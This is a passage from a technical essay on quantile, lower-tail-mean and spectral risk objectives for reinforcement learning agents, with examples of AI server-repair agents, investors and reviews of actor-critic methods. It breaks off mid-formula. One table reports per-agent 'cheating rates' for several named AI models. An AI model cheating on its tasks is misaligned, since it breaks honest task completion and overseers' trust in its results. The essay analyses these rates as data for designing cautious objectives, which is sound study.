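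The result that the investor ends up with either a fixed sum or nothing also requires that wealth cannot fall below zero. Without that floor, the investor in the example could promise to pay out money in the worst market. Each unit promised would bring in 0.12 today and raise the payoff in the other two markets by about 0.14, so the investor would always gain by promising more. The harm an AI agent does to other people has no such floor, because damage to customers doesn't stop when the agent's budget runs out, even if the designer puts a lower bound on the reward.

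### Averaging the worst outcomes

The usual remedy is the lower-tail mean, which averages the worst τ share of outcomes. Suppose an action ordinarily earns 1 but fails 1% of the time at a cost of 1,000, and that τ is 5%. The worst 5 runs in 100 consist of one failure and four ordinary runs, so the lower-tail mean is

(0.01 × (−1,000) + 0.04 × 1)/0.05 = −199.2.

The risky action has a 5th percentile of 1 and a mean of −9.01. If a safe action earns 0, an agent that maximises the 5th percentile takes the risk, while agents that maximise the mean or the lower-tail mean do not. Replacing the mean with a low quantile to make this agent more cautious would therefore have the opposite effect.

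The two tail measures are closely related. If q is the τ-quantile of the total reward X, the lower-tail mean is

q + (1/τ) × E[min(X − q, 0)],

where E denotes the average over all runs. The second term is the average shortfall below the quantile, divided by τ. In the example, the shortfall is 1,001 in 1% of runs, which averages 10.01. Dividing by 0.05 gives 200.2, and 1 − 200.2 = −199.2. A plain quantile objective leaves out this second term.

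The formula also helps with training because, when q is fixed, the expression is an ordinary average of a modified reward, which standard methods can optimise. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, train policies this way, alternating between improving the policy for a fixed modification and updating the modification from the distribution of total reward.

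Their method covers a whole family of measures. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of all the quantiles,

∫ Q_u[X] φ(u) du, with u running from 0 to 1,

where the weights φ(u) add up to 1 and never increase as u rises. A worse outcome therefore never counts for less than a better one. The ordinary mean gives every quantile the same weight, and the lower-tail mean gives equal weight to those up to τ and none to the rest. Other members of the family reduce the weight smoothly. The plain quantile is not a member, because it gives all the weight to the outcome at τ and none to anything worse.

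The lower-tail mean also has a weakness, which Moghimi and Ku call "Blindness to Success", a term from earlier work by Greenberg and others. It does not depend on any outcomes above the worst τ share. In a pass/fail task, it equals 1 − p/τ when the failure rate p is below τ, but it is 0 for every higher rate, since all of the worst runs are then failures. An agent early in training could cut its failure rate from 60% to 30% without improving the objective. One solution is to add some weight on the ordinary mean. The table applies these measures to the cheating rates at τ = 5%, with an honest run worth 1, and adds xAI's Grok 4.7, for which Faisal gives a rate of 50.9%.

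| Agent | Cheating rate | Mean | 5th percentile | Lower-tail mean | Half mean, half lower-tail mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.99 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 0.96 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The ordinary mean already ranks all four agents correctly. If every failure is equally bad and the only question is which agent fails least often, a tail measure adds nothing to the ranking. It becomes useful when an agent must weigh the chance of failure against a gain.

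An investor who replaces the quantile with the lower-tail mean still needs to choose τ carefully. For the asset with a 10% chance of a crash, the lower-tail mean at τ = 0.1 is μ − 3σ, far below the normal asset's μ − 1.75σ. But at τ = 0.2 it is μ − 1.33σ, against μ − 1.40σ for the normal asset, so the investor again prefers the crash-prone one. A larger τ brings more good outcomes into the average, which dilutes the effect of the crash.

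### Why a designer might still want the quantile

A designer who uses the lower-tail mean has to decide how bad the worst outcomes are, while one who uses the quantile only has to rank the outcomes. Few people could say whether losing a customer's data is worth −1,000 or −10,000, and in the second-to-last example, with a 1% chance of failure, that choice changes the lower-tail mean from about −200 to about −2,000.

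The quantile is also robust to faulty data. If a logging error records a reward of −1,000,000 on one run in 10,000, the lower-tail mean at τ = 5% falls by about 2,000, while the 5th percentile almost stays the same. The quantile can also still rank risky actions when losses are so extreme that their average is infinite. The lower-tail mean can't, because it is minus infinity for every risky action.

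But a recording error and a real disaster affect the quantile in the same way, so the property that makes it robust also makes it insensitive to rare failures. The quantile is also sensitive to errors in the probability of failure when that probability is close to τ. With a failure outcome of −1,000 and τ at 5%, raising the failure rate from 4.9% to 5.1% moves the 5th percentile from 1 to −1,000, but moves the lower-tail mean only from −980 to −1,000. The quantile therefore suits a designer who knows roughly how often failures happen but not how bad they are, provided that τ is well away from the failure rates involved.

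### Choosing τ and the measure

To compare how much risk each measure allows, suppose a risky action usually earns G more than the safe one but, with probability p, earns L less. An agent takes the risk if p is below the table's limit for the measure it optimises.

| Objective | Limit on p | Limit when G = 1, L = 1,000 and τ = 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | G/(G + L) | About 1 in 1,000 |
| τ-quantile | τ | 1 in 20 |
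| Lower-tail mean | τG/(G + L) | About 1 in 20,000 |

The limit for the lower-tail mean is the product of the limits for the mean and the quantile, so it is always the strictest. The quantile is stricter than the mean only if L is less than (1 − τ)/τ times G, which is 19 times at τ = 5% and 9 times at τ = 10%. When L is larger than that, a low-quantile agent takes more risk than an agent that maximises the mean. Data loss on the server is such a failure, because it is 105 worse than asking, about twenty times what a repair gains on the other nights. The mean-maximising agent would stop repairing once the chance of data loss passed about 4.7%, but the 10th-percentile agent would continue up to about 8%.

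A designer can therefore start from the highest rate r at which the worst failure would be acceptable. The plain quantile is a reasonable choice if the loss from that failure is small enough for the quantile to be stricter than the mean. It is also reasonable if nobody can estimate the losses but a failure rate of r is acceptable however large they are. In either case, τ should be somewhat below r to allow for errors in the measured failure rate.

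For rare and costly failures, the lower-tail mean is the better choice. Its τ follows from the table:

τ = r(G + L)/G.

With G = 1 and L = 1,000, a designer who would accept one failure in 10,000 runs should set τ to about 10%. A plain quantile would need a τ of 0.01% to give the same protection, and training would have to include enough runs to estimate an outcome that rare. If the formula gives a value above 1, the ordinary mean is already stricter than the designer requires.

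The estimate of the loss L need not be exact, but it's safer to set it too high than too low. If the true loss is ten times the designer's estimate, the agent will accept failures roughly ten times as often as it should. If nobody can put even a rough upper bound on the harm, the operator should block the action outright instead of relying on either measure. If a run has many steps, p is the chance of a failure anywhere in the run, which can be far higher than the chance at any one step.

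## Judging the whole run or each step

An agent that makes many decisions in a row can apply a low quantile to the total reward for the whole run, or it can apply one at every step. The two methods are equivalent for a single decision, but over a long run they can rank the same two actions in opposite orders, so the designer has to choose which method to use.

Write r_t for the reward at step t, s_t for the state the agent is then in, and β for the discount factor, a number no larger than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The whole-run quantile is

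Q_τ[r_0 + βr_1 + β²r_2 + …],

as seen from the start. The step-by-step quantile is a value V, computed backwards from the end of the run:

V(s_t) = Q_τ[r_t + βV(s_{t+1}) | s_t],

where the bar means "given that the agent is in state s_t". With averages in place of quantiles, the two formulas would give the same number, because averaging the averages of all the branches gives the overall average. Quantiles lack this property, the law of iterated expectations, as de Castro and Galvao (2019), in *Dynamic Quantile Models of Rational Behavior*, point out.

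### A gamble that the agent plans to take and then refuses

The proof by Baruník and colleagues that quantile preferences violate independence shows how to construct a case where the two objectives conflict. Suppose that τ is 0.1 and that the server agent earns 3 on the 80% of nights when nothing breaks. On the other 20%, a fault appears and the agent must choose between a safe fix, which always earns 1, and a risky fix, which earns 0 with a probability of 30% and 2 otherwise.

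| | Safe fix | Risky fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10th percentile once a fault has appeared | 1 | 0 |
| Whole-run 10th percentile at the start of the night | 1 | 2 |
| Step-by-step value at the start of the night | 1 | 0 |

At the start of the night, the risky fix looks better because it goes wrong on only 0.2 × 30% = 6% of nights. Once a fault has appeared, the chance of a bad result rises to 30%, so an agent that recalculates its 10th percentile chooses the safe fix. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan at the start includes a choice that the same objective later rejects, even though the agent has learned nothing unexpected.

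The agent's plan also depends on how common faults are. If they appear on at least a third of nights, the agent plans to use the safe fix. If they appear on between 10% and a third of nights, it plans to use the risky one. If they appear on fewer than 10% of nights, the whole-run 10th percentile is 3 whatever the agent does about them, so the objective gives it no reason to avoid even a fix that destroys the server. The objective is again insensitive to rare failures, but here this affects every decision in a rare and unfavourable branch of the run.

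Baruník and colleagues say the inconsistency arises because the quantile is non-linear. Non-linearity can't be the whole explanation, since some non-linear objectives, such as those based on exponential utility, don't make an agent reverse its plans in this way.

Inconsistency can lower the agent's reward on every night. Suppose it can give up 0.5 at the start to have the risky fix available. Its plan then has a 10th percentile of 1.5, against 1 otherwise, so it gives up the 0.5. When a fault appears, it recalculates and uses the safe fix. It ends the night with 2.5 or 0.5, instead of the 3 or 1 it could have had.

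In *Quantile Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert and Weng (2016) list three responses from decision theory. The agent can choose afresh at each step, commit to the plan that was best at the start, or follow a compromise plan that does reasonably well from every point in the run. They warn that choosing afresh can lead to results like the one above, and they train their agent to commit.

### Working backwards

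The step-by-step quantile removes the inconsistency in a different way. In the example, the agent first works out that a fault is worth 1 with the safe fix and 0 with the risky one. It then uses only the higher value to judge the start of the night. The plan therefore already includes the choice the agent will make later, so the agent never has a reason to depart from the plan.

De Castro and Galvao introduced this recursion, and de Castro and colleagues extended it in their 2025 paper. In the original model the agent's choice alone determined the next state, while the later one lets chance affect it too. A model of the server agent needs this because whether a repair works is partly chance. The later model also covers choices from a finite list and shocks that either happen or don't. One application is a job search in which a worker may keep or lose a job.

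They prove that the recursion has exactly one solution when β is below 1. Adding a constant d to every future value adds βd to the right-hand side, and a quantile never falls when all the outcomes rise. So if two sets of estimates differ by at most d, they differ by at most βd after one update, and repeated updates bring any starting guess to the same answer. This makes the recursion convenient for training a critic. The investor who kept 46% in the risky asset in a volatile market also followed this recursion.

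*Static and Dynamic Quantile Preferences* (de Castro and Galvao, 2019) presents the fact that the quantile level τ alone sets the attitude to risk as an advantage. Over a whole run, though, the agent's caution also depends on the number and length of the steps.

### What builds up over a hundred steps

Suppose each of 100 steps adds an independent, normally distributed reward with mean μ and standard deviation σ, without discounting. Good and bad luck partly cancel, so the total has a standard deviation of 10σ and a 10th percentile of 100μ − 12.8σ. The step-by-step value subtracts 1.28σ at every step, which gives 100μ − 128σ, and the chance of a total that low is less than one in 10³⁷.

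An agent that relies on the step-by-step value will therefore turn down risks that are almost certain to pay off. The table compares a risky action with a safe one that has a fixed reward, assuming the agent takes the same action at every step. It lists how much more the risky action must earn per step, on average, before an agent with τ = 0.1 will choose it.

| Steps in the run | Whole-run quantile | Step-by-step quantile |
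| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.28σ | 1.28σ |
| 10 | 0.41σ | 1.28σ |
| 100 | 0.13σ | 1.28σ |
| 1,000 | 0.04σ | 1.28σ |

Discounting doesn't close the gap. For a run that never ends, with β = 0.99, the value Baruník and colleagues use, the whole-run quantile is 9.1σ below the mean and the step-by-step value is 128σ below it.

For rare disasters, judging each step has the opposite problem and makes the agent too incautious. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of a disaster and τ is 5%. At every step the disaster lies below the quantile, so the step-by-step value is the same as if disasters never happened. But 63% of 100-step runs contain one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The agent would accept any disaster rate below 5% per step, and at a rate just under 5%, 99.4% of runs would contain a disaster. Using the 5th percentile of whole-run outcomes rules out rates above about 0.05% per step.

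The two errors have the same cause. When the steps are independent, the recursion values a run as if every step came out exactly at its own τ-quantile, which means a hundred moderately bad steps in a row and no disasters.

Lowering the τ applied at each step limits disasters better but makes the allowance for ordinary noise even more excessive. Keeping disasters to 5% of runs would require a step-by-step τ of about 0.05%. The allowance for noise would then total 328σ over the run, compared with 16.4σ for the whole-run 5th percentile.

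### The length of a step

Nothing about a task determines how finely to divide it. For an investor, He and colleagues give a formula that makes the effect of the division easy to calculate. Let b be the average yearly gain of the risky asset over the safe one, σ its yearly volatility, and α the share of wealth that the investor keeps in it by trading continuously. Over T years, the 10th percentile of growth in excess of the safe return is

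(αb − ½α²σ²)T − 1.28ασ√T.

Growth here means the logarithm of final wealth over starting wealth. Taking logarithms doesn't change which plan has the highest quantile. The average gain grows in proportion to T, but the allowance for bad luck grows only with its square root. Over a short enough period the allowance is larger, so the best share is zero. The investor holds the risky asset only when T exceeds (1.28σ/b)², which is about 18 years with an excess return of 6% and volatility of 20%. For longer periods, the best share is b/σ² − 1.28/(σ√T).

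| Period | Average gain, bT | Allowance for bad luck, 1.28σ√T | Best risky share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 0.02% | 1.6% | 0% |
| 1 year | 6% | 26% | 0% |
| 10 years | 60% | 81% | 0% |
| 20 years | 120% | 115% | 7% |
| 30 years | 180% | 140% | 33% |

The share rises gradually here, unlike in the one-period model, because continuous trading keeps it constant and larger shares slow down compound growth.

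An investor who judges the whole run sets T to its full length, while one who judges step by step sets T to the length of a step. On these figures, if conditions don't change over time, someone who judges a pension month by month at τ = 0.1 would therefore never buy shares, even with 50 years to go.

The policies of Baruník and colleagues learn from daily returns, where the allowance is about 68 times the average gain. But their investors must keep all their money in the available portfolios, so they cannot move it to a safe asset. The prediction for τ = 0.1 is therefore that the policy will favour the mixture with the mildest daily losses, almost regardless of what each portfolio earns on average.

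An engineer sets the length of an AI agent's steps, often for reasons unrelated to risk. On the unfamiliar server, a repair has a 12% chance of earning 2 or less, so an agent with τ = 0.1 asks for help. If the engineer divides the repair into ten commands, each of which visibly works or fails, the 12% chance of failure becomes a 1.3% chance per command. That is far below τ, so an agent that judges each step separately goes ahead with the repair, although it is as dangerous as before. If each command instead added a little ordinary noise to the reward, dividing the repair would make the agent more cautious. A software update that records every command as a separate step could therefore change the agent's caution even if τ stays the same.

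### Investors who keep reconsidering

In the model of He and colleagues, an investor cares about a quantile of final wealth, as in the whole-run objective, but recalculates it at every moment over the time that remains. To find out what such an investor does, they treat the investor at each moment as a separate player in a game. A plan is an equilibrium if no player gains by departing from it during the brief time that player is in charge.

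This is how they reach the result that an investor with τ below 0.5 takes no risk. It's easy to see why that plan is stable. Suppose all the later players will hold only the safe asset. A player who is in charge for a time ε and stakes an amount π changes the 10th percentile of final wealth by

π(bε − 1.28σ√ε),

ignoring interest. On the figures above this is negative for any ε under 18 years, so nobody takes the first risk. Reconsidering without pause thus leads to the same result as the step-by-step quantile with very short steps.

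Above the median, there is no equilibrium, because an investor with little time left always wants more risk. At the median, the investor picks a floor for wealth and puts a fixed multiple of the wealth above it into the risky asset. That multiple comes from the Kelly portfolio, which has the fastest long-run growth. *Dynamic portfolio selection under quantile maximization* (He, Jiang and Kou, 2025), the published version, keeps these results and still considers only plans that are linear in wealth. A nonlinear plan might allow a low-quantile investor to hold some risk.

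The outcome is very different for an investor who reconsiders at every moment but doesn't expect to. He and colleagues call this the naive strategy and derive a formula for it for the median. The table applies their formula to an investor with wealth of 100, a floor of 60 and the same market as before. The last column adapts the formula to the 10th percentile.

| Time left | Amount at risk, median | Amount at risk, 10th percentile |
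| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 94 | 38 |
| 1 year | 200 | 59 |
| 1 day | 2,600 | 640 |

In equilibrium, where the investor foresees reconsidering the plan later, someone with wealth of 100 would hold 60 in risky assets when optimising the median and none when optimising the 10th percentile. A naive investor who also optimises the 10th percentile, but doesn't foresee reconsidering, borrows more and more as the end approaches, with no limit on the risk. This happens because the best plan at each moment is to aim for a fixed sum and accept the floor if the attempt fails, and with a day left only an enormous stake can still reach a higher sum.

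With the median as the target, the equilibrium plan has a median final wealth of about 123 after ten years, while the naive investor's median is the floor of 60. An investor who commits to the best initial plan ends with about 293 half the time and 60 the other half. (In such a case, He and colleagues count the higher figure as the median.) That plan would be hard to stick to, because whenever wealth is below its starting value, the committed investor is more likely than not to end at the floor, so the median from then on is only 60.

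An AI agent that picks the action with the best quantile for the rest of the run could end up in either position, depending on whether its forecasts assume it will follow its current plan or choose again at the next step.

### Carrying a risk level through the run

An agent can optimise the whole-run quantile and still decide one step at a time, provided that it adjusts τ as it goes. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, show how to learn such a policy from experience. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an agent that moves between states.) Their agent stores the best quantile that it can still reach for every combination of state, action and risk level. It then proceeds as follows:

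1. It starts at the chosen level, such as 0.1, and takes the action with the highest stored value. That value becomes its target for the run.
2. After each step it subtracts the reward it has just received from the target, and adjusts for discounting. The remainder is what it still needs.
3. In the new state, it looks for the lowest risk level at which some action reaches that remainder. It adopts this level and chooses again.

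In the example with two fixes, the target is 2. If nothing breaks, the agent gets 3 for certain, so its risk level drops to 0. If a fault appears, only the risky fix can still earn 2, and it fails to do so 30% of the time, so the level rises to 0.3 and the agent uses the risky fix as planned. A fault has probability 0.2, so the average level is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, which is within the original 0.1. The agent can therefore accept more risk in the branches where it gains the most, as long as the average stays within the original level.

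Earlier methods needed the probability of every transition to divide up this budget. Hau and colleagues avoid this by drawing the next state's risk level uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A quantile at a random level has the same distribution as the outcome itself, so samples of the next state and a random level are enough to learn the whole-run quantile. They prove that the learning rule converges. Gilbert and Weng's earlier algorithm for the same problem worked only for tasks in which the final state alone matters, and they had only experimental evidence that it converges.

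Hau and colleagues tested the approach on seven small standard problems, each with a horizon of 100 steps. They scored every method by the 25th percentile of total discounted reward over 10,000 runs. The column for the changing risk level comes from a version that is given the transition probabilities; the version that learns from samples performed about as well. "Fresh choice" means picking, at every step, the action with the best quantile for the rest of the run, while keeping the risk level fixed.

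| Problem | Changing risk level | Step-by-step quantile | Fresh choice | Mean | Lower-tail mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cliff walk | −9.11 | −86.10 | −9.20 | −9.72 | −9.72 |
| Inventory 1 | 237.05 | 202.49 | 234.75 | 234.60 | 232.31 |
| Inventory 2 | 968.31 | 953.00 | 953.00 | 957.45 | 956.57 |
| Machine replacement | −2.84 | −20.00 | −18.21 | −2.95 | −4.12 |
| Population control | −14,348.60 | −14,348.60 | −14,348.60 | −15,077.83 | −14,348.60 |
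| River swim | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 32.8 | 50.0 |
| Gambler's ruin | 4.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.14 | 3.14 |

The changing risk level was best on five problems and tied for best on the other two. I find it more striking that maximising the mean beat the step-by-step quantile on those same five. The comparison is a little unfair, since the step-by-step method isn't designed to maximise this score. But an operator who wants few bad runs cares about this score, and on most of these problems would have done better with no caution in the objective than with the step-by-step quantile.

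These are small problems with a short list of states, and Hau and colleagues leave continuous states and actions for future work. Their method also raises the risk level after bad luck, which matters for safety at any scale because the agent gambles most when a run is already going badly. If it falls so far behind that no action can reach the target, their procedure sets the level to its maximum as an arbitrary default. The agent then picks the action with roughly the best possible outcome, however bad the likely ones are. This doesn't lower the objective, because such a run is already among the worst 10%.

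### When to use which

The whole-run quantile suits a task with a clear end and a result that matters only as a whole, such as moving a database. The agent must keep track of its risk level, and a designer can make the policy safer by changing the default. Once a run can no longer reach its target, the agent can stop or ask for help without reducing the objective. A ceiling on the risk level would also prevent the more desperate gambles before that point, though it would lower the quantile somewhat.

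Tests of such an agent have to cover the levels it will reach in real runs, including those that follow a series of failures. A tester who starts the agent in the middle of a fault at a level of 0.1 will see it choose the safe fix, but in use it will reach the same fault at a level of 0.3 and choose the risky one.

The step-by-step quantile is easier to defend when each step affects different people, because one customer's good result doesn't make up for another's loss. It also suits agents that run indefinitely, or that may restart without a record of the run so far. Each step should then be as long as the work allows, such as a whole repair rather than a single command, and the designer should fix that length before choosing τ. Disasters need a separate limit. To keep the chance of a disaster over 100 steps to 5%, for example, the chance at each step must be no more than about 0.05%.

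Replacing the quantile with the lower-tail mean at every step would make the agent take disasters into account, but it would exaggerate their probability. At τ = 5%, a 1% chance of disaster counts as a 20% chance, because it makes up a fifth of the worst 5% of outcomes. If a disaster ends the run, the agent values 100 such steps as if its chance of completing them were 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about one in five billion, when the true chance is 37%. For rare and severe failures in a long run, the lower-tail mean should therefore apply to the total reward, as it does in the method of Moghimi and Ku.

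## Training a policy with a quantile actor-critic

With the step-by-step quantile, an agent can learn from each step immediately. Janásek adapted the usual actor and critic networks to this objective in *Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Quantile* (2025), and Baruník and colleagues built their portfolio policies on the resulting algorithm.

### One update

At each step of training, the algorithm does the following:

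1. The actor assigns a probability to every action available in the current state s, and the algorithm draws one action at random.
2. The environment returns a reward r and a next state s'. The algorithm forms the target y = r + βV(s'), where V(s') is the critic's estimate for the next state and β is the discount factor.
3. It subtracts the critic's estimate for the current state from the target. The difference, δ = y − V(s), is a good surprise if it is positive and a bad one if it is negative.
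4. It raises V(s) slightly after a good surprise and lowers it by much more after a bad one.
5. If δ is zero or negative, it lowers the probability of the action that the actor has just taken. Otherwise it leaves the actor alone.

The critic's step comes from the lopsided penalty whose best forecast is a quantile. Its usual name is the pinball loss, and its formula is

|τ − 1{δ < 0}| × |δ|,

where 1{δ < 0} is 1 after a bad surprise and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.1 the loss grows by 0.1 for each unit of good surprise and by 0.9 for each unit of bad surprise. Training moves the estimate in proportion to the slope of the loss, and the slope does not depend on the size of the surprise.

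For example, suppose the server agent runs a diagnostic test that costs 1 and reaches a state that the critic values at 6. With β = 0.99, the target is −1 + 5.94 = 4.94. If the critic's estimate for the earlier state was 5.5, this is a bad surprise. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate falls by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, to 5.41, and it would have fallen to the same 5.41 if the target had been −100. A target of 5.6 would have raised it by 0.01, to 5.51, and so would a target of 500. (In a network the step changes the weights, so the amounts differ, but the ratio of nine to one remains.)

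With this ratio, the upward and downward steps cancel when there is one bad surprise for every nine good ones, so that 10% of surprises are bad. On average, an update moves the estimate V by the learning rate times τ − F(V), where F(V) is the chance that the target falls at or below V. On the familiar server, 12% of repairs earn less than 6.5, so an estimate of 6.5 drifts down by 0.002 per update. Only 4% earn less than 5.5, so an estimate of 5.5 drifts up by 0.006. The estimate for a repair therefore settles at 6, the 10th percentile.

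The actor's rule takes a little calculus. Write θ for the actor's weights and Q for the τ-quantile of the target. By definition F(Q; θ) = τ, whatever the weights are. Differentiating both sides gives

∇Q = −∇F/f,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ and f is the probability density of the target at the quantile. The density is hard to estimate, but it is positive, so Janásek drops it and keeps the direction. This leaves an instruction to reduce the chance of landing at or below the quantile, with the critic's estimate standing in for the true one. If the actor repairs and asks with equal probability and a repair lands below the estimate, a learning rate of 0.1 cuts the probability of repairing to about 48.8%. A repair that destroys customer data cuts it by no more than one that just misses.

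In effect, the actor follows Roy's safety-first rule with a moving floor. The actor reduces the chance of ending below the floor, and the critic then raises the floor until a tenth of outcomes fall below it again.

Dropping the density is harmless in a single state, but it may do harm in a network that shares its weights across many states. The density is low where outcomes are widely spread, so dividing by it would give those states more weight. Without that division, the actor learns relatively little from the states where caution matters most. *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* uses a different correction. It maximises reward subject to a limit on a quantile, and tilts its updates to allow for an asymmetric density.

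Three additions keep the training stable. One addresses the fact that the target contains one of the critic's own estimates, so an error in one state can spread to others and grow. Both algorithms therefore take V(s') from a copy of the critic that changes slowly. After each update, the copy moves 2% of the way towards the current critic in Janásek's algorithm, which closes half the gap in about 34 updates, and 1% in that of Baruník and colleagues, which takes about 69.

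The critic of Baruník and colleagues also estimates several quantiles at once, and these estimates can cross. For example, a 10th percentile of 6.2 and a 20th percentile of 6.0 cannot both be right. The training loss therefore includes a penalty of five times the overlap, here 5 × 0.2 = 1. This penalty has a slope of 5, while the slope of the pinball loss is always below 1, so the penalty outweighs the pinball loss until the estimates are back in order. The actor can also receive a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, so that it doesn't settle on one action too early.

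### A test with a known answer

Janásek tested the algorithm on a problem that economists had already solved. A consumer decides in each period how much wealth to spend and puts the rest into a single risky asset. De Castro, Galvao and Nunes had shown that the best share to invest is

β^(1/γ) × Q_τ[R]^((1−γ)/γ),

where R is the asset return, as a growth factor, and γ governs how the consumer trades the present against the future. With β = 0.95, as in the test, and γ = 0.5, for example, the consumer invests 81% of wealth at τ = 0.25, 90% at τ = 0.5 and 95% at τ = 0.75.

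De Castro, Galvao and Muchon solved the same problem earlier, in *Numerical Solution of Dynamic Quantile Models* (2023), by dividing wealth and spending into a grid. Janásek's networks avoid the need for a grid, which becomes unmanageable when a state has many variables. The networks are small, with two hidden layers of 20 units in the critic and 11 in the actor.

The networks came very close to the exact solution. At τ = 0.5, the critic's estimate for a sample state was near the true value after 5,000 updates and indistinguishable from it on the chart after 30,000. By 50,000 updates, the actor's choices clustered tightly around the best share. In 100 training runs at τ = 0.5, different starting weights led to nearly the same answer. The fit was also almost perfect at τ = 0.25 and 0.75. Janásek presents these results in charts, without error figures.

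The result is good evidence that the update rules work, but weaker evidence about low quantiles. The asset's worst return, a loss of 10%, has a probability of 30%, so the exact solution is the same for every τ up to 0.3. The problem contains no rare disaster, so it can't show whether optimising a low quantile guards against one. It also has no safe asset, so the consumer can avoid risk only by spending. When the asset holding leaves the range that the networks cover, the algorithm calculates the future value with a formula that uses the true quantile of the return, which an agent in an unfamiliar setting wouldn't know.

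The amount of data was also unusually large. Each update used 4,096 fresh transitions (a transition is one step with its reward and next state), so 30,000 updates used about 123 million. Baruník and colleagues start with five years of daily returns, or about 1,260 trading days. Replaying those days many times trains the critic further but adds no new examples of bad days.

The theory that Baruník and colleagues cite does not guarantee convergence either. They refer to Janásek's working paper for convergence guarantees, but it relies on simulations and contains no such theorem. (A journal version followed in 2026.) They also appeal to a standard argument in which the actor learns ever more slowly relative to the critic, so that the critic can keep up. But in their settings, the actor's learning rate falls from 0.005 to 0.001 and the critic's falls from 0.01 to 0.001, so the actor speeds up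 relative to the critic.

### What other algorithms optimise

Several algorithms have a quantile critic and a cautious actor but optimise different objectives. The choice between the two server fixes shows how they differ if the risky fix fails 12% of the time instead of 30%. As before, a fault appears on 20% of nights, the safe fix earns 1, the risky fix earns 0 if it fails and 2 if it works, and a night without a fault earns 3. In the table, τ is 0.1 and the last two methods use the lower-tail mean.

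| Method | What it maximises | Fix it chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Janásek; Baruník and colleagues | Step-by-step quantile | Safe |
| Jiang and colleagues | Whole-run quantile | Risky |
| Ma and colleagues | A risk measure of the reward still to come, recalculated in each state | Safe |
| Moghimi and Ku | A spectral risk measure of the whole run | Risky |

The algorithms in *Quantile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning using Two-Timescale Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Jiang, Hu and Peng, 2023) learn from complete runs. The basic one has no critic and instead keeps a single number, q, that tracks the τ-quantile of total reward. After each run, q rises by τ times a small step size if the total reward was above q, and otherwise falls by 1 − τ times the same step size. When q falls, the algorithm also lowers the probability of every action taken in the run. Janásek's actor rule is adapted from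 this algorithm.

Optimising the whole run gives the actor a vague learning signal. At τ = 0.1, nine runs in ten contribute nothing to the actor's update, and the tenth penalises all of its actions equally, although perhaps only one in a hundred caused the low reward. Jiang and colleagues prove that the method converges if the distribution of total reward is smooth and the quantile has a single peak as a function of the policy's weights. The second condition is unlikely to hold for neural networks, so the method may find only a local maximum. Even when both conditions hold, their error bound shrinks slowly. With the best step sizes, halving it takes about eight times as many runs, compared with the usual four times for sampling error.

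A faster version updates the policy several times per run by also learning from the opening part of each run. It maximises the sum of the quantiles for runs of different lengths, which introduces an error. The error is small if later rewards are heavily discounted. For 100-step runs cut at 50 steps or later, with rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the error is at most 0.02, and the total discounted reward is at most 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound on the error is 237, which is too large to be informative because the total discounted reward is at most 63.

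In *DSAC* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a distributional soft actor-critic, the critic learns the whole distribution of the reward still to come. Its target for a state's 10th percentile uses all of the next state's quantiles, whereas the target of Baruník and colleagues uses only the next state's 10th percentile. For an agent that uses the risky fix, the method of Baruník and colleagues gives the start of the night a value of 0, because a fault has a 20% chance and the 10th percentile after a fault is 0. *DSAC* gives it a value of 2, the true 10th percentile of the whole night, because only 2.4% of nights end at 0.

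Once the critic outputs a distribution, a designer can apply a risk measure to it and train the actor on the result. Ma and colleagues offer the variance, the lower-tail mean and a measure from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gambles. This method is easy to add to existing software, but Moghimi and Ku argue that it often produces suboptimal policies. It applies the measure afresh in each state, so the resulting policy is not guaranteed to maximise either the whole-run measure or the step-by-step one.

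Once a fault has appeared, the worst 10% of risky fixes all earn 0, so the agent prefers the safe fix, which earns 1. But measured from the start of the night, the worst 10% of nights with the risky fix consist of 2.4 percentage points that earn 0 and 7.6 that earn 2, for an average of 1.52. With the safe fix, the average is 1. Choosing the safe fix after a fault therefore lowers the measure that the agent's designer meant to raise.

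Moghimi and Ku avoid this by giving the policy two more inputs, the reward so far and the current discount, so that it can choose each action by its effect on the total. For the lower-tail mean, the actor then maximises the average of a modified total that depends on the size of a failure, unlike the objective in the quantile algorithms. On the familiar server, a reward of −100 for data loss falls 106 short of the 10th percentile and a reward of −5 falls 11 short, so data loss counts nearly ten times as much as the smaller failure.

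Moghimi and Ku compared their approach with that of Ma and colleagues on a simulated market in which an asset's price tends to return to its long-run level. Both agents trained on the lower-tail mean at the 20% level. Over 10,000 simulated runs, they scored about the same on that measure, but Moghimi and Ku's agent earned more on average. When Moghimi and Ku changed only how their own algorithm applied a different risk measure, applying it step by step again gave a more conservative policy with a lower average. In this market, the simple step-by-step method reduced the agent's reward without making it safer. Moghimi and Ku also have a version that learns from a fixed set of recorded runs and keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, which is useful where trial and error would do damage.

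Optimising the lower-tail mean at every step poses another difficulty, because the policy gradient normally requires the agent to know how changed transition probabilities would affect the outcome. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, propose an approximate gradient that avoids this requirement for policies that choose from a list of actions. The plain quantile is easier in this respect, since its critic needs only one sampled transition at a time.

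### Too few bad runs

All of these methods learn about bad outcomes from the bad outcomes they have seen. For n independent runs, the sampling variance of an estimated τ-quantile is roughly

τ(1 − τ)/(n f²),

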